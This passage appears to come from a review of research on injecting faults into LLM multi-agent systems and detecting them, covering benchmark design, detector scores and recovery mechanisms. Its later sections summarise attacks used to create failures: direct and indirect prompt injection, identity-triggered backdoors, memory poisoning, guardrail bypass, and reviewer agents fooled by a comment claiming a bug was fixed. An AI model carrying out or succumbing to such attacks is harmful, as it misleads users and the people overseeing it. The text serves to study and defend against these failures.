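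Leaks can also remain without any marker. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found two in their own data for *CatchBench*. The first was in a test of whether detectors can spot tools that an agent doesn't need. One of the data sources always listed the needed tool first, so a rule that flagged every tool except the first found all 510 unneeded tools with no false alarms, without reading the tools' names or permissions. The second was in records of real runs, which they edited so that a step relied on an outdated version of a file or lost the link to something it depended on. The edits broke a pattern that held throughout the unedited records, and a check for that pattern identified them perfectly.

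Zhao and colleagues now accept an injected fault as evidence only if it meets five conditions:

1. It corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. No simple rule can find it from traces of how the data was made.
3. Injected and clean runs are otherwise statistically comparable.
4. The label does not depend on any detector.
5. People have confirmed that it is a real fault.

Neither of their own injected datasets met all five conditions. AgentChaosBench clearly meets the one on labels, because the injector writes them. Its audit is automatic, so it lacks human confirmation. A bigger worry is that simple rules may detect the faults. Every delay lasts about 15 seconds, whereas real slowdowns vary, and if the reserved arguments of the looped calls appear nowhere else, a text search would find the loops. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing whether such rules work. Others could test this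 on the full data, but when the paper appeared, only the experimental code and a sample of the traces were public. Zhang and colleagues promised to release the rest, including the audit and scoring scripts.

The median trace is about 108,000 tokens long and the longest about 638,000, more than many models can read. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a shorter, structured view with one line per span, giving its type, name, status, duration, output size, number of identical repetitions and the start of its output. In their example, a span of 13,802 characters shrinks to 245. The view doesn't compare spans with normal behaviour, because making that comparison is part of the detector's task.

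### One delayed response, from injection to score

Suppose the SQL Assistant has a query tool that normally answers in 0.4 seconds.

1. The researchers run a question without a fault. Langfuse, the tracing software, logs a tool call of 0.4 seconds.
2. They run the same question with an interceptor that holds back the tool's response. The agent waits, receives the correct result and carries on.
3. The new trace contains a tool call of 15.4 seconds and no error. The injector separately records which call it delayed.
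4. The audit compares the two traces and finds the 15 seconds.
5. The researchers strip the markers. The label, in a file of its own, gives the fault type (tool latency), the kind of span, the tool's name and the number of the call.
6. The detector reads the trace and returns a ranked list of possible faults, with "no fault" among the options, and cites spans as evidence.
7. A script compares the list with the label.

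If the detector lists "A2A latency, tool latency, no fault", it is wrong on top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first answer, but right on top-3. If the first span it cites belongs to the query tool, it also gets the location right. It still gets no credit on the strictest score, which requires the right location and the right fault type ranked first.

The mistake would be easy to make. If the tool call happens inside a delegation, the delegation also takes 15 seconds longer, so the trace contains several slow spans and the detector has to pick the innermost. A duration of 15.4 seconds is also not suspicious in itself, since an ordinary span in the Book Writer takes 132 seconds in the example that Zhang and colleagues print. The detector needs information, or an assumption, that this particular tool should be fast.

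### What the detectors got right

Zhang and colleagues tested five language models on the structured view, without giving them worked examples. The fault-type percentages cover the 250 faulty traces. The location percentages cover only 225 of them, because context overflow has no location label. The last row shows the expected score of a detector that ranks the eleven options at random.

| Detector | Type, top-1 | Type, top-3 | Location | Type and location | Clean runs recognised |
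|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.6% | 24.0% | 23% | 8% | 1 of 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.6% | 31.2% | 20% | 9% | 14 of 25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.2% | 28.0% | 27% | 16% | 12 of 25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.2% | 35.2% | 27% | 15% | 24 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.8% | 34.0% | 31% | 22% | 22 of 25 |
| Random ranking | 9% | 27% | – | – | 2 of 25 |

The top-3 scores are worse than they look, because three random guesses out of eleven include the right answer 27% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give the random score only for top-1. The scores are low partly because some models did not always finish their answers. A third of Qwen3.5-9B's outputs ended before it had produced a ranking, and doubling the length limit barely helped.

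Results also differ greatly between faults, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the number of cases, out of 25, in which the right fault was among the first three answers. Random lists would include it in about 7.

| Fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Best of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| A2A timeout | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| A2A latency | 13 | 7 | 13 |
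| Tool latency | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Infinite loop | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Agent misroute | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Context overflow | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Tool misroute | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Output corruption | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Guardrail bypass | 1 | 1 | 1 |

DeepSeek-v4-pro did well on the two faults that put an error message in the trace. On the other eight it listed the right fault in 38 of 200 cases, or 19%, which is below chance. It may still have learned something from those traces, because a detector that sees no problem puts "no fault" first, and Zhang and colleagues found that this was the usual answer to a bypassed guardrail. The smallest model's 8 of 25 on context overflow isn't a sign of skill, because that model also named the fault in many unrelated cases and recognised only one clean run.

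DeepSeek-v4-pro missed 23 of 25 infinite loops, even though the structured view prints the number of identical calls. This is possibly because harmless repetition is common in these systems. In one Book Writer run, for example, the framework polled its event queue 1,591 times with the same input.

A short program could probably do better than a language model on such faults. Zhang and colleagues rate four of the ten as easy (tool failure, A2A timeout, tool latency and the loop) because each leaves a sign that software can read directly. Rules that caught only these four would score 100 out of 250, or 40%, well above the best language model. Zhang and colleagues did not test any rules, so nobody knows how many false alarms they would raise, and rules written from the benchmark's own description would have an unfair advantage. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) examines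 statistical monitors that work without a language model, partly on 1,002 episodes with injected faults.

The best result, 24.8%, comes from a test of five models with one prompt. None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a higher score may be possible on the same traces. When DeepSeek-v4-pro was run again, 48% of its first answers changed, although its average moved by less than a point. A developer who ran it twice on the same trace could therefore easily get two different diagnoses. The false alarm rates are based on 25 clean runs, so DeepSeek-v4-pro's three false alarms are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 31%.

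DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 21.6% with the complete traces and 24.8% with the structured view, even though the complete traces cost 8.6 times as much. The text cut from the structured view therefore probably doesn't explain the model's low score.

### A clean run for comparison

Several of the signs can be recognised only by comparison with normal behaviour, so Zhang and colleagues also gave detectors the clean trace of the same input. Top-3 accuracy rose by 3.9 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 4.9 for Qwen3-4B and 10.7 for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B gained 55 points on context overflow and 35 on tool latency, where it only had to compare two numbers. Some detectors also got better at spotting misrouted calls. Results on output corruption fell by 5 to 15 points, perhaps because a tool's output can differ between runs for harmless reasons and a plausible wrong answer is hard to tell from a correct one.

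Including a clean run for comparison doubles the length of the input, and Qwen3.5-9B failed to produce a ranking in more than half of these cases. A developer whose system fails on a user's request may also have no clean run of that request. For durations and output sizes, a record of each tool's normal values might work as well.

Detection of guardrail bypass did not improve, and the benchmark may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues define guardrail bypass as letting through a request that the guardrail should block, but they explain the result by saying that the guardrail also returns "pass" on a harmless input in the clean run. Both can't be true of the same case. A working guardrail would have blocked a rule-breaking request in the clean run, so comparing the two runs would expose the bypass. If the request was harmless, the forged "pass" matches the guardrail's normal verdict and there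 is nothing to detect. The requests seem more likely to have been harmless, since the same five inputs are used in every condition. In that case, the score of one hit in 25 doesn't measure whether detectors can spot a guardrail that has let something dangerous through.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) deliberately includes undecidable cases. Zhu and Pu generate pairs of traces in which the fault entered at different steps but the text shown to the detector is byte-for-byte identical. The only justified answer is that the evidence doesn't point to a single step. Prompting the detectors to check, before answering, whether the evidence pointed to a single step reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three of five models. The other two named a step every time.

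### llmmas-otel: injecting faults into one's own system

AgentChaosBench is a fixed set of traces. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, instead offer a tool, llmmas-otel, that developers can attach to a system they already have. The developer marks a few points in the code, such as the start of a phase or a message between agents, runs a task once without faults, and runs it again with faults switched on. The tool can delay or drop a message between agents or cut it short, make a tool time out or return malformed output, and simulate a rate limit or network error at the model. AgentChaosBench has no lost or shortened messages. (AEGIS and AgenTracer perturb runs too, mainly to produce labelled failures for attribution, and MAS-FIRE does so to test how well teams cope.)

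Seyedghorban and colleagues record the fault in the trace, along with its type and the rule that triggered it. A developer needs this information to see what a fault did, but anyone who uses the traces to test a detector has to remove it first. The tool does not yet compare the two runs automatically.

In a trial with 30 programming tasks, each run five times per condition, they delayed a single operation by one second and measured

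$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{runtime with the delay} - \text{runtime without it}}{\text{length of the delay}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the run took one second longer. In a small two-agent demonstration, the mean was 1.05 for a delayed model call and 1.30 for a delayed message. In ChatDev, the means were 48.1 and 59.2. Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small delay that cascades through later steps.

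A simpler explanation is that ChatDev's runs differ in length anyway, because the model's answers vary, and dividing that variation by the one-second pause makes it look like amplification. A pause doesn't change the text that the agents read, so unless it triggers a timeout, it has no obvious way to cause 48 seconds of extra work. The medians were only 13.9 for the model call and 6.6 for the message, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the average. Comparing one set of runs without a pause to another would show whether ordinary variation is this large, but the paper reports no such comparison.

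### AgentTelemetry: what does the trace have to record?

A detector may fail because it reasons badly or because the trace lacks the evidence. *AgentTelemetry* (Balusu, 2025) varies what the trace records. Its software package builds on OpenTelemetry and records nine kinds of span, with separate ones for guardrails, delegation and memory. By default, it stores model names, token counts and costs but not the text of prompts and answers. According to Zhao and colleagues, Balusu injects 14 types of fault in the accompanying benchmark and records them under five telemetry conditions to find out which faults each one can expose. The benchmark covers 2,940 configurations and ranks ways of recording, whereas AgentChaosBench keeps the recording fixed and ranks detectors.

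According to its package page, AgentTelemetry detects all eight fault types "at FDR = 1.0". The page doesn't define FDR, which usually stands for false discovery rate. A false discovery rate of 1.0 would mean that every alarm was false, so Balusu presumably means the fault detection rate. But a program that flags every run would also have a fault detection rate of 1.0, and the page gives no false positive rate.

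Zhu and Pu used AgentTelemetry's instrumentation to separate detecting a fault from finding its source. In their runs, a team has to update a given record, such as a support ticket. The injector makes one component pick a valid reference to the wrong record. Several steps later, the system follows that reference and successfully updates the wrong record. A final check then reports the mismatch. Of the 312 traces, 216 contain such a fault and 96 are clean.

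With the full trace, the five models found the step where the wrong reference entered in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu then kept only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's generic conventions. Detection remained nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 99.5%, but the models found the right step in at most 0.5% of cases. Detection is easy here because the trace includes the final check's verdict, so the model only has to read it.

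Removing the record of which reference each component chose reduced every model's accuracy at identifying the step where the fault entered to zero. This is largely by design, because the faulty traces come in pairs that differ only in where the wrong reference entered, and without this record the two traces in a pair are identical. But logs that keep only the default fields often lack the same information, so a developer could learn that the team updated the wrong ticket and be unable to tell which agent chose it.

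## What do injected faults do to a team of agents, and how often does nobody notice?

AgentChaosBench scores a detector that reads a trace after the run has ended. Researchers also inject faults to measure a team's tolerance, which is how often the agents still complete the task. Tolerance is a poor measure of a detector's skill. For example, an injector might change the hotel price in the researcher agent's message, and the planner might later reopen the hotel's page to find the address and pick up the right price. The team has then tolerated the fault although no agent noticed it, but a detector that misses the altered message in the trace has still failed.

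In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, the fault-injection researcher Meiklejohn (2026) sees such experiments as a complement to MAST, which sorts failures that had already happened.

### MAS-FIRE: fifteen faults, three systems

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 faults, eight within a single agent and seven between agents, and injects them in three ways.

| Method | Faults | Example |
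|---|---|---|
| Modify a prompt | Role ambiguity, blind trust, conflicting instructions, ambiguous instructions | "Sort by revenue descending" becomes "Organize the data appropriately" |
| Rewrite an agent's output | Inexecutable plan, loss of critical information, memory loss, context-length violation, hallucination, wrong tool, wrong parameter, malformed parameter | The agent chose a calculator, and the injector substitutes a web search |
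| Reroute messages | Message cycle, message storm, broadcast to unrelated agents | One message reaches the same agent many times |

GPT-5-mini wrote the faults that had to sound plausible, such as hallucinations. Ordinary code produced the others, for instance by cutting old messages from an agent's history.

Jia and colleagues tested three systems, each on its own benchmark. MetaGPT passes programming tasks down a fixed line of roles, but every agent can read a shared pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and its judge agent sends faulty answers back for revision. In Camel, a "user" agent and an "assistant" agent shop together on a simulated website.

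| System | Tasks | Success without faults, GPT-5 | Success without faults, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 164 | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Table-Critic | 400 | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| Camel | 251 | 37.8% | 33.0% |

The robustness score, like the ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use, measures success with faults relative to success without them. The shared pool helped when the injector removed critical information from a message. MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its successes in that case, and Camel kept about 67%. The revision loop helped with bad plans, where Table-Critic scored above 89% and MetaGPT scored as low as 44%.

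Jia and colleagues conclude that closed loops neutralise "over 40% of faults" that cause a linear workflow to collapse. The figure seems to come from a 45-point gap between two teams' scores on bad plans, not from a count of faults. One team writes programs and the other reads tables, so the difference in tasks could account for part of the gap. Only MetaGPT received all 15 faults, while Camel received nine and Table-Critic eight.

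Corrupted instructions hurt performance the most. With conflicting or ambiguous instructions, MetaGPT scored at most 13.7% and Table-Critic between 16.7% and 40.5%. But these scores partly measure whether the task was still possible. An agent told to "organize the data appropriately" can't know that the benchmark requires a descending sort by revenue. Some agents recognised that the request was vague, but their system gave them no way to ask the user for clarification.

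### Grading the recovery

A final success rate doesn't show whether a team repaired the fault or got lucky. Jia and colleagues therefore calculate three further rates for each fault:

$$O = \frac{N_{\text{triggered}}}{N_{\text{total}}}, \qquad L = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}}}{N_{\text{triggered}}}, \qquad S = \frac{N_{\text{succeeded}}}{N_{\text{triggered}}}.$$

$O$ is the share of runs in which the system responded to the fault, $L$ the share of those responses that fixed it, and $S$ the share that ended in a completed task. Each rate is calculated separately for four sources of recovery: the system's structure (such as retries and revision loops), fixed rules in its code, the wording of its prompts, and the model's own reasoning. GPT-5 labelled the responses, and its agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.94.

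MetaGPT's code has rules for duplicated and misdirected messages, and they filtered out every one. More than 93% of those tasks succeeded. Hallucinations, which the injector created by replacing facts in MetaGPT's messages with plausible false ones, were much harder to fix. With DeepSeek-V3, the agents' reasoning fixed 11% of these cases, and 23% of the tasks succeeded. With GPT-5, it fixed 42% of them, and 45% of the tasks succeeded.

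Camel repaired every tool fault that its structure responded to, yet only 68% to 82% of those tasks succeeded. Jia and colleagues attribute such gaps to damage that remains after the repair, but Camel's results may simply vary from run to run. It solves little more than a third of its tasks, and the success rate covers only those it happened to solve in one attempt without injected faults. It would probably have failed some of them in a second fault-free attempt too, but Jia and colleagues don't report one.

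The first rate, $O$, is not a reliable measure of how often a team notices a fault. Jia and colleagues put it at 100% for blind trust, reasoning that a fault in the prompt always triggers a prompt-level response. But MetaGPT fixed between 2% and 12% of these faults and completed none of the tasks.

### Does a stronger model make the team more robust?

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek-V3 on every benchmark when no faults were injected. In MetaGPT, it also handled hallucinations and inexecutable plans about 17 points better, because it could find the correct facts in the shared pool.

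Blind trust reversed the order in Table-Critic. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally, then inserted errors into that agent's reasoning. The team kept 70.6% of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 and only 6.3% with GPT-5. GPT-5 obeyed the corrupted instruction and approved the errors, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked anyway. (The paper gives the share of GPT-5's *failed* cases in which the judge accepted the errors as 93.68%. That is exactly 100 minus 6.32, so it is more likely the share of all cases that failed.)

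Meiklejohn finds this result the most provocative and concludes that agents should be able to question what they receive. That is reasonable advice for messages from other agents, but in this test the order to trust came from the judge's own system prompt. Developers also put legitimate instructions there, and a model that disregards one instruction may disregard the others. "Capability paradox" is also too broad a name for the reversal. In MetaGPT and Camel, blind trust reduced both models to zero. With confused roles, GPT-5 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 in Table-Critic (79% against 91%) and Camel (61% against 70%) but better in MetaGPT (32% against 24%).

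### From a broken connection to an unaffordable hotel

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies only faults in the messages between agents and follows each fault through four stages. The Lisbon team shows how these differ.

| Stage | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The technical disturbance | The connection breaks before the researcher's message is complete |
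| Symptom | What the receiving agent sees | "€95 a night", without the words "in January" |
| Consequence | What changes in the team's later work | The planner sets aside €380 for the hotel |
| Outcome | Whether the task succeeds | The user gets an itinerary that costs too much |

The same network fault can produce different symptoms. Of 3,600 runs with network-level disturbances, 36.0% showed none of the symptoms the researchers tracked. A fixed delay made the message late in 58.3% of cases and caused a timeout in the other 41.7%. An agent that sees a timeout therefore can't tell what caused it. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept corrupted text, so a developer who wants to test how agents handle false content has to alter the message itself.

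In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 100 tasks from five sets: three simulated websites from WebArena (a shop, a shop's administration pages and a Reddit-like forum), software repairs from SWE-bench, and office work from TheAgentCompany. They ran each task three times for every combination of three topologies, three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) and seven conditions, one of which had no injected fault. That makes 18,900 runs, and further tests bring the total above 29,000.

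In the *sequential* topology, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. The *flat* topology is the same, except that a copy of the worker's evidence also goes directly to the deciding agent. In the *hierarchical* topology, a supervisor delegates to the worker, then checks the evidence and decides alone.

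The injector can act on the request to the worker, the observation returned by a tool or website, or the handoff of the worker's evidence. The main experiment uses six faults. One is a lost request, and the other five occur at the handoff, where the evidence is missing, past its deadline, incomplete, altered, or replaced by an outdated message.

Of the 16,200 scheduled faults, 15,882 reached their target before the run ended. The fault had a consequence in 89.4% of these runs, and the team failed its task in 80.2%. In 1,457 runs, the team succeeded even though the fault had visibly changed its work.

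### A second path to the evidence

The 80.2% failure rate is an average across topologies with very different results. The flat topology succeeded in 53.0% of its faulted runs, the sequential in 3.3% and the hierarchical in 3.2%. Some of these tasks would have failed without any fault, so Zhou and colleagues also counted only the runs whose fault-free counterpart had succeeded. Of those, 96.5% to 97.2% failed in the sequential and hierarchical topologies, and 36.8% to 61.6% in the flat one, depending on the model.

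The copy of the evidence explains the difference. In the sequential topology, if the handoff is lost, the deciding agent never learns what the worker found. In the flat topology, the direct path still delivers the evidence, because the software copies it before the injector touches the message. The flat topology's success rate was 66.5 points higher than the sequential one's when the evidence was lost, and 42.3 points higher when it was altered. When the fault hit the request or the observation, the topologies differed by less than 0.7 points, because the worker had not yet produced any evidence for the direct path to carry.

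The next table gives the success rate with DeepSeek V4 Flash after a single lost message, for shop administration tasks that the team had completed when no fault was injected.

| Topology | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

Teams here often succeeded despite a lost observation because the worker queries the website repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues checked 110 such runs in the sequential and hierarchical topologies. The worker received a later table from the site in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. On the forum, in SWE-bench and in TheAgentCompany, the agents never tried to get the information again, and no run with a lost request or observation succeeded.

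Five of the six main faults strike the handoff, so the experiment favours the flat topology. Its lead would shrink if more faults struck at the earlier points, so the figures of 53% against 3% do not estimate what a second path would achieve in daily use.

An earlier experiment ranked the topologies differently. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Jen-tse Huang and colleagues, a different group from the one that built MASLab, made one agent in each of six systems unreliable. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, hierarchical systems lost 5.5 points of performance on average, flat ones 10.5 and linear ones 23.7.

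The two studies use the same words for different designs. In one of the hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues tested, a judge hears from two debaters who have worked on the same question, while the supervisor in the newer experiment hears from one worker. Both results fit a simpler rule, that a team copes better if the agent that decides has a source of information that the fault did not affect. Which sources qualify depends on the fault. A second copy of the worker's message protects against a bad connection, but if the worker has misread the hotel's prices, both copies contain the same mistake and only a second worker would help.

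Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the topology with changing the model on 1,408 faulted cases. Switching to the flat topology rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. In the MAST data, the model mattered more than the framework, but those failures arose in the agents' own work, whereas no model can recover a message that never arrived.

### Failures without a signal

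Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failures. Of these, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent, meaning the team neither rejected the message nor stopped. The rate of silent failures depends almost entirely on which fault was injected.

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrives incomplete | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Outdated message replayed | 10.0% |
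| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost | 0% |
| Deadline missed | 0% |

An agent can easily tell when an expected message never arrives, but to notice that a well-formed message is missing three fields, it has to know that they should be there. Incomplete evidence caused 69.6% of the silent failures, so the overall silent failure rate of 20.7% depends on the mix of faults that the researchers chose. They would have found almost no silent failures if they had tested only lost messages, and would have found that most failures were silent if they had tested only incomplete ones.

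Missing records add to the uncertainty. If 80.2% of the 15,882 faults ended in failure, there were about 12,700 failures, and roughly 4,400 of them lack a complete record. The share of failures that went unnoticed in this experiment could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 48%.

Some silent failures would not have misled a user. In a forum task that Zhou and colleagues print as an example, the verifier accepted a message without three required fields, but the team still gave the right answer. The run counts as a failure because success can also require that the delivered evidence supports the answer. That standard is sensible for work that somebody has to audit, but it produces higher failure rates than checking only the answers would.

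"Silent" also describes the team's own reaction. A detector given a list of the fields a message should contain could find the gap in the trace at once. Without that list, it might do no better than the verifier. In AgentChaosBench, the language models rarely identified an altered tool output.

The second path did little to reduce silent failures. Moving from the sequential to the flat topology cut the share of runs that failed from 94.6% to 32.1%, but the share that failed silently fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%, so the proportion of failures that gave no warning rose from 18.6% to 51.6%.

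In the flat topology, an incomplete message often did more harm than no message. The next table gives success rates after a fault at the handoff. The first column shows the range across the three models for tasks that succeeded without a fault. The other two columns pool the models.

| Tasks | Evidence lost | Evidence incomplete | Evidence altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 92.7–100% | 2.3% | 33.3% |
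| SWE-bench | 78.9–100% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| TheAgentCompany | 42.9–100% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| Shop | 0–53.3% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the results in the middle column to the first three sets of tasks requiring explicit evidence. This can't be the whole explanation, because the direct path still delivered all of that evidence. Perhaps the deciding agent uses the copy when it receives nothing from the verifier, but relies on the verifier when it receives an approved message. The scoring may also penalize the run for the verifier's mistaken approval.

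Huang and colleagues similarly found that conspicuous faults can be an advantage. When they raised the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did better, because other agents noticed the errors and asked for a correction. In one run, an agent asked for an inserted bug to be fixed, and the fix also removed an older bug that nobody had pointed out.

### When protection fails

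Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. *Execution protection* resends lost requests and discards duplicates. *Evidence protection* checks whether a message contains what the task requires and, if not, fetches the information again. Of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, execution protection prevented 72 and evidence protection prevented the other 34. They didn't overlap because resending a request doesn't fix a message that arrived with a field missing, and checking contents doesn't help when no message arrived.

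With incomplete evidence, protection raised success from 55.6% to 100%. On a set of forum tasks, it raised success from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same rate as without any fault.

The protection stopped working when the fault also reached the replacement. Zhou and colleagues corrupted the evidence in 18 runs per condition and counted the successes with neither protection and with both.

| What the fault reaches | Sequential | Flat |
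|---|---|---|
| The first handoff | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| The first handoff and every replacement | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every path, including the direct one | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In the bottom row, the check can still reject the bad evidence, but the team has no source of better evidence. Similarly, if a hotel page showed last year's price, the Lisbon team would get the same wrong price every time it fetched the page.

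The flat team's verifier worked poorly even when the team succeeded without protection. In one set of faulted runs, the unprotected team completed every task, although 97.2% of the runs contained a record of an agent accepting bad evidence. Evidence protection removed these errors but left the success rate unchanged, so a developer who looked only at success would have seen no reason to install it.

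The check also needs a list of what each message must contain. This list is easy to write for a benchmark task, and for the Lisbon team it might require a date beside every price. In open-ended work, the developer may not know in advance which details will matter. Huang and colleagues avoided the need for a list by having a language model inspect every message and by telling each agent to challenge the others. In a three-agent programming team, one agent with corrupted instructions had lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0. They also found that agents reviewing code in all six systems could be misled into accepting a faulty line if it had a comment saying that somebody had already corrected the bug.

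## How can hallucination and bias be provoked on demand, and can a detector catch them?

A fault injector can delay a tool's response by 15 seconds, but it can't make a model hallucinate. MAS-FIRE works around this by replacing facts in an agent's message with false ones. This is a fair test of how the other agents react, but the agent that sent the message never hallucinated, so its reasoning, running time and token use come from a normal run. A detector that looks for signs of hallucination in that data needs runs in which the model itself made something up.

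Runs with unprovoked hallucinations can be rare. For *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey collected 175 runs with no injected fault, and an automatic check found hallucinations in nine. The agent had invented a figure to calculate with in only two of those. Dubey had decided beforehand that fewer than ten cases would be too few to judge a detector, and so drew no conclusion. Deliberate provocation produced plenty of fabrications but left only two normal runs, and Dubey's monitor needs 15 to establish a baseline.

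Solomon and colleagues used questions with known answers to provoke hallucination and bias in two small applications they had built, HalluCheck and BiasCheck. They then sorted the runs by whether an agent had failed.

### Three agents and a known answer

| Application | Agent | Task | Counts as a failure if the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCheck | First | Answer a question about a short passage | Gives an answer too far from the reference answer |
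| | Second | Say whether the passage supports the answer | Approves a wrong answer or rejects a right one |
| | Third | Guess the question from the passage and the answer | Guesses a question too far from the original |
| BiasCheck | First | Answer a question with three options | Picks one of the two wrong options |
| | Second | Confirm or change that answer | Ends up with a wrong option |
| | Third | Say whether the question gives enough context | Finds enough context in an ambiguous question |

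HalluCheck takes its passages and questions from SQuAD, a public dataset with more than 100,000 questions. BiasCheck uses BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes that Nguyen and colleagues also gave to their groups of agents.

HalluCheck's agents answer in their own words, which makes their answers harder to grade than multiple-choice ones. Solomon and colleagues therefore compare the first agent's answer with the reference in three ways: whether the two match exactly, how many words they share (calculated as an F1 score), and how similar their meanings are (where 1 means identical). The answer counts as a hallucination if it isn't an exact match, the word overlap is below 0.45 and the similarity is below 0.6. It counts as correct if it matches exactly, the overlap is above 0.55 or the similarity is above 0.7. Answers that fall between these limits are treated as uncertain. For the third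 agent, a guessed question counts as a hallucination if its similarity to the original question is below 0.45, and does not if the similarity is above 0.55.

These rules can penalise reasonable behaviour. Suppose a passage says that Maria Silva designed a hotel and later owned it, and the question asks who designed it. The answer "The hotel was designed by the architect Maria Silva" is correct, but only two of its nine words are in the reference answer, "Maria Silva". The overlap is therefore only 0.36, and the label depends entirely on the similarity score. The third agent, given the passage and the name, might guess that the question was "Who owned the hotel?" That guess fits everything the agent was shown, but it could still count as a hallucination. It would not count under the definition in MIRAGE-Bench, which requires an agent to contradict or go beyond its context.

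BiasCheck has a milder version of the same problem. Its third agent counts as biased whenever it overlooks an ambiguity, even if no stereotype played a part.

### The other five applications

Solomon and colleagues took the remaining failures from attacks on applications that do more ordinary work.

| Application | Platform | Agents | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCheck | CrewAI | 3 | Hallucination |
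| BiasCheck | CrewAI | 3 | Bias |
| Trip Planner | CrewAI | 3 | Direct prompt injection |
| Instagram Post | CrewAI | 5 | Indirect prompt injection |
| Real Estate Team | CrewAI | 3 | Memory poisoning |
| Trip Planner, adapted | LangGraph | 3 | Direct prompt injection |
| GenFic, a story writer | LangGraph | 5 | Direct prompt injection |

The direct injections come in three forms. One makes the model write in a format the software can't parse, which leads to repeated attempts and a form of exhaustion. Another adds false information to the user's request. The third is a backdoor, which changes an agent's behaviour only under a condition tied to the agent's identity. The indirect injection is a web page that keeps sending the agent to further pages. The memory attack puts false text into a database the agents consult.

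For each application, Solomon and colleagues collected more than 2,000 normal runs. They also prepared a validation set and a test set, each with 200 traces, half of which contained a failure. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini in the main experiments and on OpenAI's o3-mini in a second round.

A "normal" run of the Trip Planner is one without an attack, but its itinerary may still contain errors. If an agent occasionally misread a hotel price during those 2,000 runs, the detector may have learned to treat that mistake as normal.

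### How an autoencoder recognises an unusual run

The detector never sees a description of hallucination or bias. It learns what normal runs look like and flags those that differ.

1. *Measurements.* For each agent's turn, the software calculates 35 numbers from the trace, including durations, token counts, tool failures, output lengths and repeated actions.
2. *Text.* A small language model turns each output into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
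3. *Compression.* An autoencoder, a type of neural network, squeezes its input into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from it. One autoencoder handles the measurements and another the embeddings, and both take the order of events into account. A third joins the two short lists and compresses and rebuilds them in turn. This third one is the combined detector.
4. *Training.* The networks practise on normal runs only, until what they rebuild is close to what went in.
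5. *Comparison.* For a new run with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and rebuilt values $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$, the reconstruction error is

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

6. *Threshold.* If $e$ exceeds a fixed limit, the detector flags the run.

Unusual runs produce larger errors because they break the patterns that an autoencoder learns from normal runs. Suppose the autoencoder receives two numbers, the count of model calls and the tokens used in thousands, but must compress them into one. In normal runs each call uses about a thousand tokens, so one number is enough to rebuild both. A run with 6 calls and 6,400 tokens comes back as 6.2 and 6.2, with a mean squared error of 0.04. For a run with 4 calls and 20,000 tokens, the closest the network can get is 12 and 12, with an error of 64.

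An autoencoder that flags unusual runs may flag successful ones and miss failures that look ordinary. When the Lisbon team's researcher reads the January price instead of the June one, its message has the usual length, cost and wording, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error would probably be small. A run can also look normal but have nothing to do with what the user wanted. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), another autoencoder for agents, addresses this mismatch by also training the network to match each task with the steps that belong to it.

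Solomon and colleagues train only on normal runs, but they choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on the validation set, and half of that set is failures of the same kind as those in the test. A developer with no examples of failures would have to set the threshold from normal runs alone, and might get worse results.

### Is 0.66 a good score?

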